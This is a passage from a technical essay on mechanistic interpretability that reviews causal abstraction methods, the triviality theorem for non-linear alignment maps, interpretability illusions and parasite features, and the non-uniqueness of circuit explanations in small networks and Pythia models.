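F and G can be any functions, and here they are small neural networks. The map is invertible however complicated they are, because subtracting G(new a) from new b recovers b, and subtracting F(b) from new a then recovers a. More layers or more neurons make the map more flexible.

With rotations, both procedures that use verdicts fitted much worse in the third layer, as before. With a ten-layer non-linear map, both fitted nearly perfectly in every layer, even on swaps that weren't used to train the map. The earlier conclusion that the network holds the verdicts in its first layer and then combines them therefore depends on allowing only rotations. The third layer may still hold both verdicts in a form that no rotation can separate, or the map may compute them again from whatever still distinguishes the inputs. The IIA would be high in either case.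 *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where in the network each variable is.

The non-linear maps also succeeded on networks with random weights. For the procedure with two verdicts, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer, where chance is about 50%. Simpler maps gradually caught up as the network learned the task.

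This goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The theorem needs this assumption because an exact abstraction must also match the network on runs without a swap. On those runs, the map converts the activations into new coordinates and back without changing them, so an untrained network still makes its usual mistakes. But the researchers calculated IIA only from runs with a swap, where the map can change the activations in ways that produce the right answer. Comparing IIA with the network's ordinary accuracy, as Sutter and colleagues did, helps identify an untrained network, but it can't reveal that the algorithm is wrong when the network does the task well.

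### Indirect object identification

The second set of experiments used language models and a task called indirect object identification. A model reads text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana", the person who receives the mango. The task became a standard example in the field after Wang and colleagues described a circuit for it in GPT-2 small.

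Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. The algorithm answers with the other name. In the example, the giver is named second. If we replace the variable with its value from a text in which the giver is named first, the algorithm predicts "Kristi".

Sutter and colleagues used four models, with 31 million to 410 million weights, from Pythia, a family of language models that researchers can study at many points in their training. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet before any training, a non-linear map in the middle layer gave a perfect IIA for all four. After full training, the scores were lower for the two smallest models, perhaps because their activations had become concentrated in a few directions, which makes information harder for the map to use.

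The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every step, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues lean towards the view that rotations measure what the model has learned, while the larger maps supply the algorithm. They say they can't justify this formally. They also note that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

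The IIA fell from near-perfect to low when Sutter and colleagues tested a map on texts with names it had not been trained on. The map had apparently learned to handle particular names instead of finding a general record of who gave something to whom. A language model that has learned the task should handle unfamiliar names too, so a map that fails on them has not captured how such a model works.

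### The algorithm that stayed near chance

One algorithm for hierarchical equality keeps only the first item until the final step. Its IIA on the trained network stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map, including the non-linear one. If this network meets the theorem's assumptions, there must be a map that gives 100%.

Sutter and colleagues think their reversible network was too small to express such a map. It could memorise 1,000 training swaps, reaching an IIA above 99% on them, but with 1.28 million training swaps the IIA never rose above 55%, even on those same swaps.

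The trained network also made the job harder. Sutter and colleagues measured how close together the activations for different inputs could get:

| Smallest distance between two inputs | Raw inputs | Third layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdicts on both pairs | 0.085 | 0.0003 |
| Different verdicts on at least one pair | 0.16 | 0.015 |

In the third layer, inputs with the same verdicts can be about 50 times closer together than inputs with different verdicts, compared with only about two times among the raw inputs. A trace of the first item remains, but a map would need to make very fine distinctions to recover it. The algorithm fit the third layer to some extent during the first half of training, but the fit faded in the second half, as one would expect if training gradually shrinks differences that don't affect the verdicts.

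Geiger, Harding and Icard draw a different lesson from these experiments, emphasising how hard it was to find the required mappings, even for researchers who knew they existed. This is fair for the algorithm with the first item, but Sutter and colleagues had no such difficulty with the two procedures that use verdicts, or with indirect object identification on untrained models.

The failure is still somewhat reassuring, because it shows that the maps people can train don't fit everything. Here the non-linear map failed to fit the same algorithm that rotations had failed to fit. But a larger map, or fewer training examples, would change which algorithms fit, and nobody has a principled reason to draw the line in one place instead of another.

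### What linear maps can miss

Allowing only linear maps blocks the construction in the proof, but a network may encode a variable in a way that no linear map can isolate. For example, in *Recurrent neural networks learn to store and generate sequences using non-linear representations* (2024), Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks learned what they called "onion" representations, which store each symbol as the direction of a vector and the symbol's position as the vector's order of magnitude.

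An invented example with two symbols, A and B, shows why a rotation fails here. Suppose the symbol in first place adds 1 along its own direction, the one in second place adds 0.1, and the one in third place adds 0.01.

| Sequence | Along A | Along B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, A | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| A, B, B | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| B, B, A | 0.01 | 1.10 |

Changing the first symbol from A to B moves the activations 100 times as far as changing the third symbol from A to B, along the same line. A swap along that line transfers all three symbols together, and no rotation gives each position its own direction. Reading the decimal digits one at a time would separate the positions, but that isn't a linear operation.

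It is unclear how often this happens in large language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained model. Other researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. But a rotation can isolate the plane containing the circle, even though it can't turn the angle into a coordinate. *Parasite Features* (2026) cites a growing number of findings like these and recommends more flexible maps when simple ones fail, but warns that flexible maps make spurious matches more likely.

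Sutter and colleagues call this choice between missing real variables and finding spurious ones the non-linear representation dilemma. Between linear and unrestricted maps, a more complex map usually gives a higher IIA, but there is no agreed standard for how much added complexity a given increase in IIA justifies.

Researchers faced the same choice earlier with probes, small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can memorise the right answers, so high accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the variable. Some researchers checked how much a probe could memorise. Others reported accuracy at each level of complexity, or preferred the probe that allowed the shortest total description of the data. Sutter and colleagues think none of these proposals settled the matter. All could be adapted to alignment maps, and *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark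 by Arora and colleagues, already applies the memorisation check.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) may offer a more principled reason to prefer linear maps. The idea is that a harder task has fewer solutions, so two networks that solve it are more likely to resemble each other. The paper proves that two minimal networks that solve the same tasks are related by a linear mapping if they use ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. But this result covers mappings between networks, not alignment maps from a network to an algorithm. It is also unclear whether large trained networks are close to minimal.

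### Accepting the theorem

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and change what they expect from the word "implements". Their definition uses an invertible function to translate the network's variables into new ones, then groups the new variables into those of the algorithm, as in constructive abstraction. The definition is relative to a class of permitted translations, such as all linear functions. If every translation is permitted, nearly every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, and they accept this consequence.

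They illustrate the consequences with a circuit for hierarchical equality that works out the verdict on the first pair, then works out the final answer separately, straight from the four items:

```
D1 = 1 if A1 = A2, else 0
D2 = 1 if the answer for A1 to A4 is True, else 0
C  = D2
```

The circuit never computes a verdict on the second pair. But we can define B1 as D1, and B2 as 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise. B2 is always the correct verdict on the second pair. We can recover D1 and D2 from B1 and B2, so the translation is invertible, and the translated circuit is exactly the pair-by-pair procedure.

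The interventions become stranger under this translation. Fixing D1 at 0 doesn't change the circuit's answer, so to imitate fixing B1 at 0, we must also give D2 a new rule that makes it 1 when the third and fourth items differ. Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really use the pair-by-pair procedure. Geiger, Harding and Icard understand the intuition but attribute it to our sense of what makes a good explanation, not to the meaning of implementation.

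The translation still lets people answer what-if questions about the circuit and control it, as their view of causal explanation requires. Every change to B1 or B2 corresponds to an operation on the circuit that has exactly the predicted effect and leaves the other variable unchanged. Excluding the circuit would require a further condition, such as that variables be "natural" or meet some independent standard for representation. Geiger, Harding and Icard even suggest reading the theorem's proof as a recipe for controlling a network with any algorithm one likes.

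This reply is consistent, but the recipe is less useful than it sounds, because choosing activations for each mixed pair in the two-input example meant working out the algorithm's answer first. Somebody who already has that answer gains little from making the network produce it. Accepting the reply also means that saying a network implements an algorithm conveys almost no information unless researchers add which translations they allowed.

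### Predicting what happens on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore put the extra demand on explanation. A good explanation should help people predict what a network will do in cases they haven't observed. People who study a network see only a sample of its behaviour, and usually want to know what it will do on other inputs or after further training. The tasks that interest them are also open-ended, so no list of examples covers them.

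Their example is a child who can do hierarchical equality with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child uses the pair-by-pair procedure and can tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down, we should expect the child to succeed with a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows. A child who failed would apparently have a notion of sameness that covered only some kinds of thing. To pass a similar test, a network must turn unfamiliar inputs into the right values of the algorithm's variables, in the same place as before. A map that works like a lookup table has no useful entry for an arrow, so we would expect it to fail in the way the low scores on new names show. Sutter and colleagues also conclude that generalisation should have a crucial role in this kind of analysis.

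But predicting the network's answers is not enough. Every correct procedure for hierarchical equality gives the same answers for shapes and arrows, so a network's success with arrows isn't evidence for one over another. The internal variables have to contribute to the prediction, for instance by letting us predict which new inputs the network will get wrong.

Huang and colleagues tried this in 2025 with language models, using only linear maps. In one task, a model must decide whether a price lies between two numbers, and the prompt may give the price in an unusual currency such as Turkish lira. Suppose researchers have located two variables on prompts in dollars, one for whether the price is above the lower number and one for whether it is below the upper number. They can then check whether the model uses the same variables when the price is in lira, and expect a correct answer only if it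 does. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that locating causal variables helped to predict behaviour on variants of a task where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they applied an algorithm they already used to the new input.

This is good evidence that linear maps can find variables that remain useful beyond the examples used to locate them. It supports requiring generalisation more than it supports requiring linearity, because Huang and colleagues didn't test non-linear maps. A small non-linear map might predict failures just as well, or better where a variable has an onion-like encoding. A direct comparison would train rotations and non-linear maps of several sizes on the same prompts, then use each to predict mistakes on new names or currencies. It should also include untrained networks, in which a trustworthy method ought to find nothing.

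The result would also depend on which new inputs researchers chose. A map that still works when dollars become lira might fail when the question is worded differently, so passing one such test supports the algorithm only for a certain range of inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restriction on maps to vary too, both between brains and artificial networks and between sets of tasks.

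## How simple mappings can still mislead

The triviality theorem relies on maps flexible enough to perform the algorithm's computation themselves. Simple maps can't do that, but a false description can still pass its tests even when the map only matches single neurons with single variables.

### Two inputs that are always equal

Here is a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1:

```
x3 = x1
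x4 = x2
x5 = x3      (the output)
```

The output depends on x1. The network also copies x2 into x4, but x4 affects nothing. Suppose we consider only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), so that x1 and x2 are always equal.

The proposed causal model is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. If Y1 stands for x1, Y2 for x3 and Y3 for x5, the chain describes the network correctly. If Y1 stands for x2 instead, the chain wrongly makes x2 the cause of the output, yet it passes every test on equal inputs:

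| Input (x1, x2) | Intervention | Network's output | Prediction of the false model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | Set x3 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Set x3 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | None | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | None | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show the error, but they use inputs outside the agreed range.

No causal model guarantees anything beyond the inputs it covers. For any network and any true abstraction of it, we can build a second network that behaves identically on those inputs and differently on one extra input. This doesn't excuse the false model, because it is already wrong on the input (1, 1), where x1 produces the output and x2 does nothing, and the failure on (1, 0) only reveals that mistake.

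Another objection is that networks often learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and break on contrived ones, so we should accept explanations that hold for a narrow range of inputs, as long as we state the range. The false model would then come with the condition "x1 = x2". Its predictions are all correct under that condition, but it is still wrong about the cause.

The error is easy to expose by setting x2 to 0 on the input (1, 1), which leaves the output at 1. The restricted form of constructive abstraction doesn't require this test because it covers only states that the network's inputs produce. The handmade equality network needed that restriction, but here it lets the false model pass, so researchers should vary correlated inputs separately wherever they can.

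### An illusion in a three-neuron network

Swaps along a direction can mislead even when the inputs vary freely. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that copies its input x to its output:

```
h1 = x      h2 = 0      h3 = x
output = 2·h2 + h3
```

In ordinary runs, h3 carries the input to the output. The neuron h1 is "causally disconnected", meaning it varies with the input but can't affect the output. The neuron h2 is "dormant", meaning it could affect the output but is always 0.

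With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source input, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We swap along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, which is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The base's coordinate along this direction is 0.71, and the source's is 3.54. Replacing the base's coordinate with the source's adds 2 to both h1 and h2, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, even though the swap didn't change h3. The difference in h1 between the inputs causes the swap to change h2, which changes the output.

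The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the swap creates a pathway that the network doesn't use in ordinary runs.

They then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small when it performs indirect object identification, the task of naming the person who receives something. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names in one MLP layer, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP layer contributes very little to the task.

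Makelov and colleagues took the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, and measured the percentage by which each swap reduced this difference. At 0% the difference is unchanged, and above 100% the wrong name scores higher on average.

| What they swapped | Fall in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
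| The part of that direction that affects the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of that direction that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

One direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, although the layer as a whole had almost none. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that can't reach the output. In the residual stream, removing the corresponding part made little difference. MLP layers are prone to such illusions because they have more neurons than outputs. This one has 3,072 neurons and 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected from the output, which leaves plenty of room for a direction that separates the inputs. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's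 weights with random ones.

They report the same pattern for facts in GPT2-XL, where a swap could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also show that a common method of editing facts in a model's weights is roughly equivalent to such an intervention. This would explain why these edits had worked in layers that didn't seem to store the fact, and it means a successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact is stored.

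### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". Several of them developed DAS, and they see these directions as discoveries about how networks distribute information. They argue that genuine information can easily overlap with directions that later layers ignore, because training does not force the two to be separate. A large disconnected part therefore does not prove that a direction is spurious.

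Their main example applies the test from the table to h3 in the small network, which both sides accept as genuine. The part of that direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along it from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so h3 appears to fail too. But the output is this low only because the vector is shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as in the original experiments, makes the output exactly 5, so h3 passes, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the loss. The illusory direction also passes, because after rescaling, the part that affects the output is the same for both directions. Their conclusion still holds for this network, since the test can't distinguish the genuine direction from the illusory one.

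Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the labels are artificial in such a small network. Rotating its three neurons can make the illusory direction take the role of h3. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP layer with the residual stream, which are separate components.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They regard an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and note that the preference for the right name can fall by half without changing any answers, as when its probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. The effect in GPT-2 is larger than that example suggests. The right name starts out about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and a 46.7% fall in the preference would make it only about 6.5 times as likely. Makelov and colleagues argue that this matters because several components normally contribute to the answer, so three such components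 together would change it.

The criticism of the experiment on facts is more damaging. Each direction was tested on the single pair of facts it was learned from, so it may just return whatever answer the source gives.

The two groups nearly agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for name order, they got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. But they don't explain well why swapping the whole MLP layer has no useful effect. The layer could contain two signals about name order that cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that this happens in almost every MLP layer between two components that communicate. I think "illusion" is a fair word if the direction is supposed to show where GPT-2 handles name order in ordinary runs, but not if the aim is only to control the output.

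### Parasite features

An illusion of this kind needs a disconnected direction and a dormant one. *Parasite Features* describes a broader problem that needs neither. It can arise when one direction separates inputs by some property and another steers the output, but the network doesn't use the first to control the second. If an alignment map joins the two, a swap makes the property appear to control the output. The paper calls the result a parasite feature.

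Its main example is a false rule of English grammar, that a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are". A competent language model writes "is" after both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter". If we add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, the model's behaviour can't change.

Suppose a model has a gender coordinate, which is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and a number coordinate, which is −1 for both. The verb becomes plural when the number coordinate rises above 0. Swapping the component along the 45° direction, (1, 1)/√2, from "woman" into "man" adds 3 to each coordinate of "man". This moves "man" from (−3, −1) to (0, 2), so the verb changes from "is" to "are".

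| Base | Source | Base after the swap | Verb | Verb under the false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | man | (−3, −1) | is | is |
| man | woman | (0, 2) | are | are |
| woman | man | (0, −4) | is | is |
| woman | woman | (3, −1) | is | are |

The false rule has perfect IIA on pairs of different genders. Only the woman-to-woman pair shows that the rule is wrong, because that swap changes nothing and the model still writes "is". Man-to-man pairs alone would not have revealed the error, so a test must include pairs that share each value of the variable, as well as ordinary runs without a swap.

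How the researchers score these pairs matters as much as whether they include them. The training data in *Parasite Features* included pairs of the same gender, but the target for them was no change in the verb, whereas the false rule requires "are" whenever the source is a woman. The experiment therefore shows that a map can link gender to verb number, but not that the whole false rule is an abstraction of the model.

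The paper's theorem for linear maps has the same gap. Under the theorem, any such pair of directions passes the test if the groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. The proof counts a swap within a group as successful when the output stays the same. This is correct only if the network already gives the algorithm's answers in ordinary runs, which the theorem doesn't list as a condition. The grammar example fails that condition, but an algorithm for a task the network does well can meet it, and then swaps between inputs that share a value won't reveal that the mapping is misleading.

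### Rotations and more expressive linear maps

The example worked with a rotation because the two genders were far apart. A rotation can't turn a small difference into a large one. Suppose the gender coordinate is only −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". The 45° swap then turns (−1, −1) into (0, 0), so the number coordinate is not above 0, and no other angle moves it further.

A general linear map can. One such map uses these coordinates:

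```
a = gender
b = number − 2·gender
```

"Man" has a = −1 and b = 1, and "woman" has a = 1. If we give "man" the a of "woman" and keep b, the number coordinate becomes b + 2a = 3, so the verb becomes plural. The swap changes number by twice the difference in gender. *Parasite Features* also proves a theorem for rotations, but under stricter conditions, mainly that the two groups of inputs are far apart compared with the distance the swap must move along the steering direction.

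The researchers compared rotations with only slightly more expressive maps, which rotate all the activations and then apply a linear map to two of the resulting coordinates. They swapped one of these two coordinates. For the false grammar rule, they trained both kinds of map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 other pairs. In Pythia-1b, the rotations had some effect, but the more expressive maps had a stronger and more consistent effect.

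The more expressive map produced a larger effect than a rotation in only one of two other models. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5b, a swap typically multiplied the odds of the predicted verb by about 8 with a rotation and 17 with the more expressive map. In GPT2-medium, the figures were about 13 and 12. The paper suggests that rotations may already find parasite features in GPT2-medium, but leaves the question open.

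A made-up grammar rule is unlikely to fool anyone, but the second experiment used a variable that researchers had taken seriously, the carry in two-digit addition. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) had included it in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change 91 to 81.

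Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but rotations failed to find a carry variable in it. The more expressive map succeeded, with its best result in layer 20. Someone who looked only at the IIA would probably conclude that the model has a carry variable and that rotations were too simple to isolate it.

### Checks and what they can miss

A control experiment provides the best evidence against that conclusion. The researchers kept the same sums and the same layer, but trained the map to change the answer by a number other than 10 when the carry changed. For every number from 1 to 9, at least 96.6% of swaps succeeded. No sensible method of addition changes an answer by 7 because the carry changed. The success with 10 is therefore weak evidence that the network computes a carry, since training a map succeeds just as readily with variables that nobody thinks the network computes.

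A second check examines the plane formed by the two coordinates that the linear part of the map uses. The researchers moved prompts to points all over this plane and recorded how the output changed. For the carry, sums with a carry and sums without one separated along one diagonal, but moving between the two groups along that diagonal did not change the answer. The answer rose or fell by 10 along the other diagonal. When the researchers trained the same kind of map on actual subject-verb number agreement, singular subjects lay where the model produced singular verbs and plural subjects lay where it produced plural verbs, as expected if the model uses the variable.

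The third check is ablation. Removing the two coordinates from layer 20 reduced accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at about 99.1%. The model evidently doesn't need the plane to add, but it might still use it, because language models can compensate for missing components. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) points out that tests which change one thing at a time miss causes when any one of several is sufficient. For example, if two neurons both record a carry and either is enough to add 10, removing one changes nothing, even though the network uses both. *Parasite Features* therefore treats its ablation as strong evidence but not proof.

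The test that Makelov and colleagues use would detect the inert gender neuron. It would remove the disconnected gender coordinate from the 45° direction, leaving only the number coordinate, which is the same for "man" and "woman". But a real language model also uses gender, for example to choose between "he" and "she", so its gender direction is connected to the output and the test doesn't remove it.

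Testing on new inputs doesn't catch every parasite feature either. In another experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers tied the topic of a review to its sentiment, so that entertainment counted as positive and food as negative. They tested the map on nouns and adjectives left out of its training. Swapping the topic still made the target sentiment about 37 times more likely relative to the other, because a direction that separates food from entertainment also works for new foods and shows. The model's ordinary judgements follow the adjectives, which shows that the description is false.

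These results don't rule out a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which may encode one non-linearly. The notion of a parasite feature is also less exact than the theorems suggest, because it depends on the two directions being "causally independent", which the paper defines only informally. For gender and verb number, we can judge independence from what we know about English. For the carry, the property and the output are obviously related, so researchers have to establish independence using the same kinds of intervention that made the parasite look genuine.

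## When several descriptions fit one network

Sometimes several descriptions of a network pass the same tests, and nothing marks any of them as false. This differs from the problem of a parasite feature, which lets a false description pass its tests. Statisticians call a model's parameters identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions leave only one possible set of values. Two numbers that add up to 10 aren't identifiable from their sum alone, but they are if we also know that the first is larger by 2. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply the term to neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity.

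The standard has to stay fixed because descriptions at different levels of detail can all be true, as the subtraction and remainder versions of Euclid's method are. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting only if they explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but name different algorithms or different places in the network.

Researchers usually search for such explanations in one of two ways. Some find a circuit and then work out what its neurons compute. Others write down an algorithm and then look for its variables in the network. Each search can have more than one result at each of its two steps:

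| What stays fixed | What can vary | What every candidate passes |
|---|---|---|
| One behaviour | The circuit | It gives the network's answers when run alone |
| One circuit | The reading of its neurons | Each neuron's value follows from the values before it |
| One network | The algorithm | Its IIA is 100% |
| One algorithm | Its location in the network | Its IIA is 100% at that location |

### Listing every description of a small network

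Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that a computer could test nearly every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They removed every possible combination of neurons and connections and ran what was left on its own. They found 85 of these smaller networks that still computed XOR perfectly.

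They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A gate counted if some cut-off on the neuron's activation separated the inputs where the gate outputs 0 from those where it outputs 1. On average, a circuit had about 536 complete readings, and all the circuits together had 45,543.

The opposite search started with two logical formulas for XOR and tested every possible set of neurons as a match for their intermediate steps. It found 159 matches with perfect IIA, including some for each formula, not counting matches contained in a wider one.

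Both numbers rose steeply with network size. Networks with two neurons per hidden layer had a median of 38 circuit readings and 8 perfect matches, while those with five had medians of 910,000 and 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. If anything, these figures are too low, because the search skipped the larger circuits and never read a group of neurons as a single gate.

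Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of descriptions, though only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected a reduction because a network with more to do has less spare capacity. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Each of these, joined to the intact earlier layers, is a working circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least as many.

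Such counts exaggerate the number of competing descriptions. Adding a neuron that doesn't affect its output to a perfect circuit makes another perfect circuit, but few people would call that a new theory of the network. Similarly, a variable that passes unchanged from one layer to the next can be correctly located in either layer. Both locations are stages of one causal pathway, although Méloux and colleagues treat different locations as conflicting because they imply different pathways.

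### Two readings of one circuit

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network. It has two neurons in each hidden layer, which we can call a and b in the first and c and d in the second. Two of the readings agree about all four neurons and differ only in the last step:

```
a = 0 if both inputs are 1, else 1
b = 1 if both inputs are 0, else 0
c = 0 if a = 1 and b = 0, else 1
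d = 1 if a = 1 or b = 1, else 0

Reading 1:   output = 1 if c = 0, else 0
Reading 2:   output = 1 if c = 0 and d = 1, else 0
```

| Inputs | a | b | c | d | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings disagree only when c and d are both 0. No input produces that state, but an interchange intervention can. If we run the network on (0, 1) but give d its activation from (1, 1), Reading 1 predicts an output of 1 and Reading 2 predicts 0. The network's output can match only one of these predictions. Both readings stay on the list because the standard for readings doesn't include such swaps.

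Descriptions can also differ on what each neuron detects. Neuron a is most active on (0, 0), less active on inputs with a single 1, and least active on (1, 1). It detects "not both" if we use a low cut-off for counting it as active, and "neither" if we use a higher one. The same is true of b.

If we write each reading as a table of zeros and ones for the four input pairs, the 24 readings reduce to six different tables. Readings with the same table differ only on combinations of values that no input pair produces. In all six tables, one of the neurons a and b indicates whether both inputs are 1 and the other indicates whether both are 0, but the tables differ in which neuron does which. A description that gave each neuron three possible values wouldn't require choosing between these assignments.

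Much of the variety in this circuit therefore comes from a weak test and from forcing graded activations into yes-or-no variables. Stricter tests help but don't guarantee a single answer, since all 159 matches for the first network passed every swap.

### Interchangeable circuits in Pythia

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can run a search several times and compare the results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues did this with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). The models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words, so after "A B C D ... A B C" the right answer is D. The researchers kept the task the same but varied how common the words were in the models' training text, using four frequency bands and a mixture of them.

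The search algorithm, ACDC, tests the connections between a model's components one at a time. It replaces the value a connection carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated part. If the model's output probabilities barely change, ACDC removes the connection permanently. Running three searches for each model under each of the five conditions produced 75 circuits.

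The circuits seemed to specialise. In all but the smallest model, circuits for rare words were larger than circuits for common words. Circuits for the same band also overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands. In the largest model, they shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, compared with 36.6% for different bands. The low overlap in both cases matters more than the gap, because it means that repeating a search on fresh examples of the same kind produced a largely different circuit.

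Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested the effect of these differences by starting from the connections that appeared in all five conditions and adding those that only one band's circuits contained. The additions improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Circuits from repeated searches within one band also did about equally well on each other's test examples.

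Redundancy would explain this pattern. If either of two connections can carry the same information, ACDC can remove one but then has to keep the other. Small differences between examples can determine which one it removes. The resulting circuits contain different connections, although the model has both and uses them for the same job.

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have detected a real one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether the network should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six networks, ablation confirmed that copying depended on the attention layers and that using the table depended on the MLP layers. Circuits for the same rule shared about 79% of their connections, while circuits for different rules shared about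 21%. Connections specific to one rule did not contribute to the other.

These results are good evidence that the frequency bands don't have separate mechanisms, but the circuits are not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words got 92.1% of the more common words right, while circuits for more common words got only 71.7% of the rarer ones right. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Even so, a common-word circuit alone would leave out something the model needs for rare words.

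One of the supporting tests is also weaker than its score implies. Swapping the residual stream at the last word between bands made the four larger models give the source's answer at least 94% of the time. The swap worked best in late layers, where the stream probably already holds the answer. The result suggests that the bands store answers in the same form, but it provides little evidence about how the models find them.

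A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results for transfer between bands, but the circuits for rare words were not larger. In both tasks, the circuits consisted of connections between whole components, so they would not have shown differences between word positions or between features inside a component.

### When a difference between circuits is a difference in computation

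Two circuits can have different connections but perform the same computation, just as two wires can carry the same signal. To count as different computations, they should also differ in some intermediate value or in the result of some intervention, at the level of detail in question. The clock and pizza versions of modular addition meet this condition because their scores respond differently to a − b. The Pythia circuits mostly don't meet it, as far as anyone has tested.

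This condition is harder to apply to two separate networks, which have no connections in common. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to decide whether two networks share an interpretation without first identifying it. They define an interpretation as an algorithm at a chosen level of detail, and treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

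The method approximates this principle by making variants of each network, changing components that don't matter for the task so that each variant should still implement the same interpretation. It then tests whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Similarity is measured by how well a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, the other network should be about as similar as a variant is, so each should be the more similar one about half the time.

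The method makes n such comparisons from each network's side and counts how often the network's own variant is closer. With s for that count, the score, called congruity, is

```
congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|
```

With n = 10, there are 20 comparisons. Congruity is 0 if a network's own variant is closer in all 20, and 1 if it is closer in 10.

Sun and Toneva first tried the method on networks whose procedures they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Networks with the same procedure had high congruity. The average was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score seems to reflect how closely procedures are related.

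They then studied indirect object identification, for which earlier studies had described one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one across Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger model in the same family.

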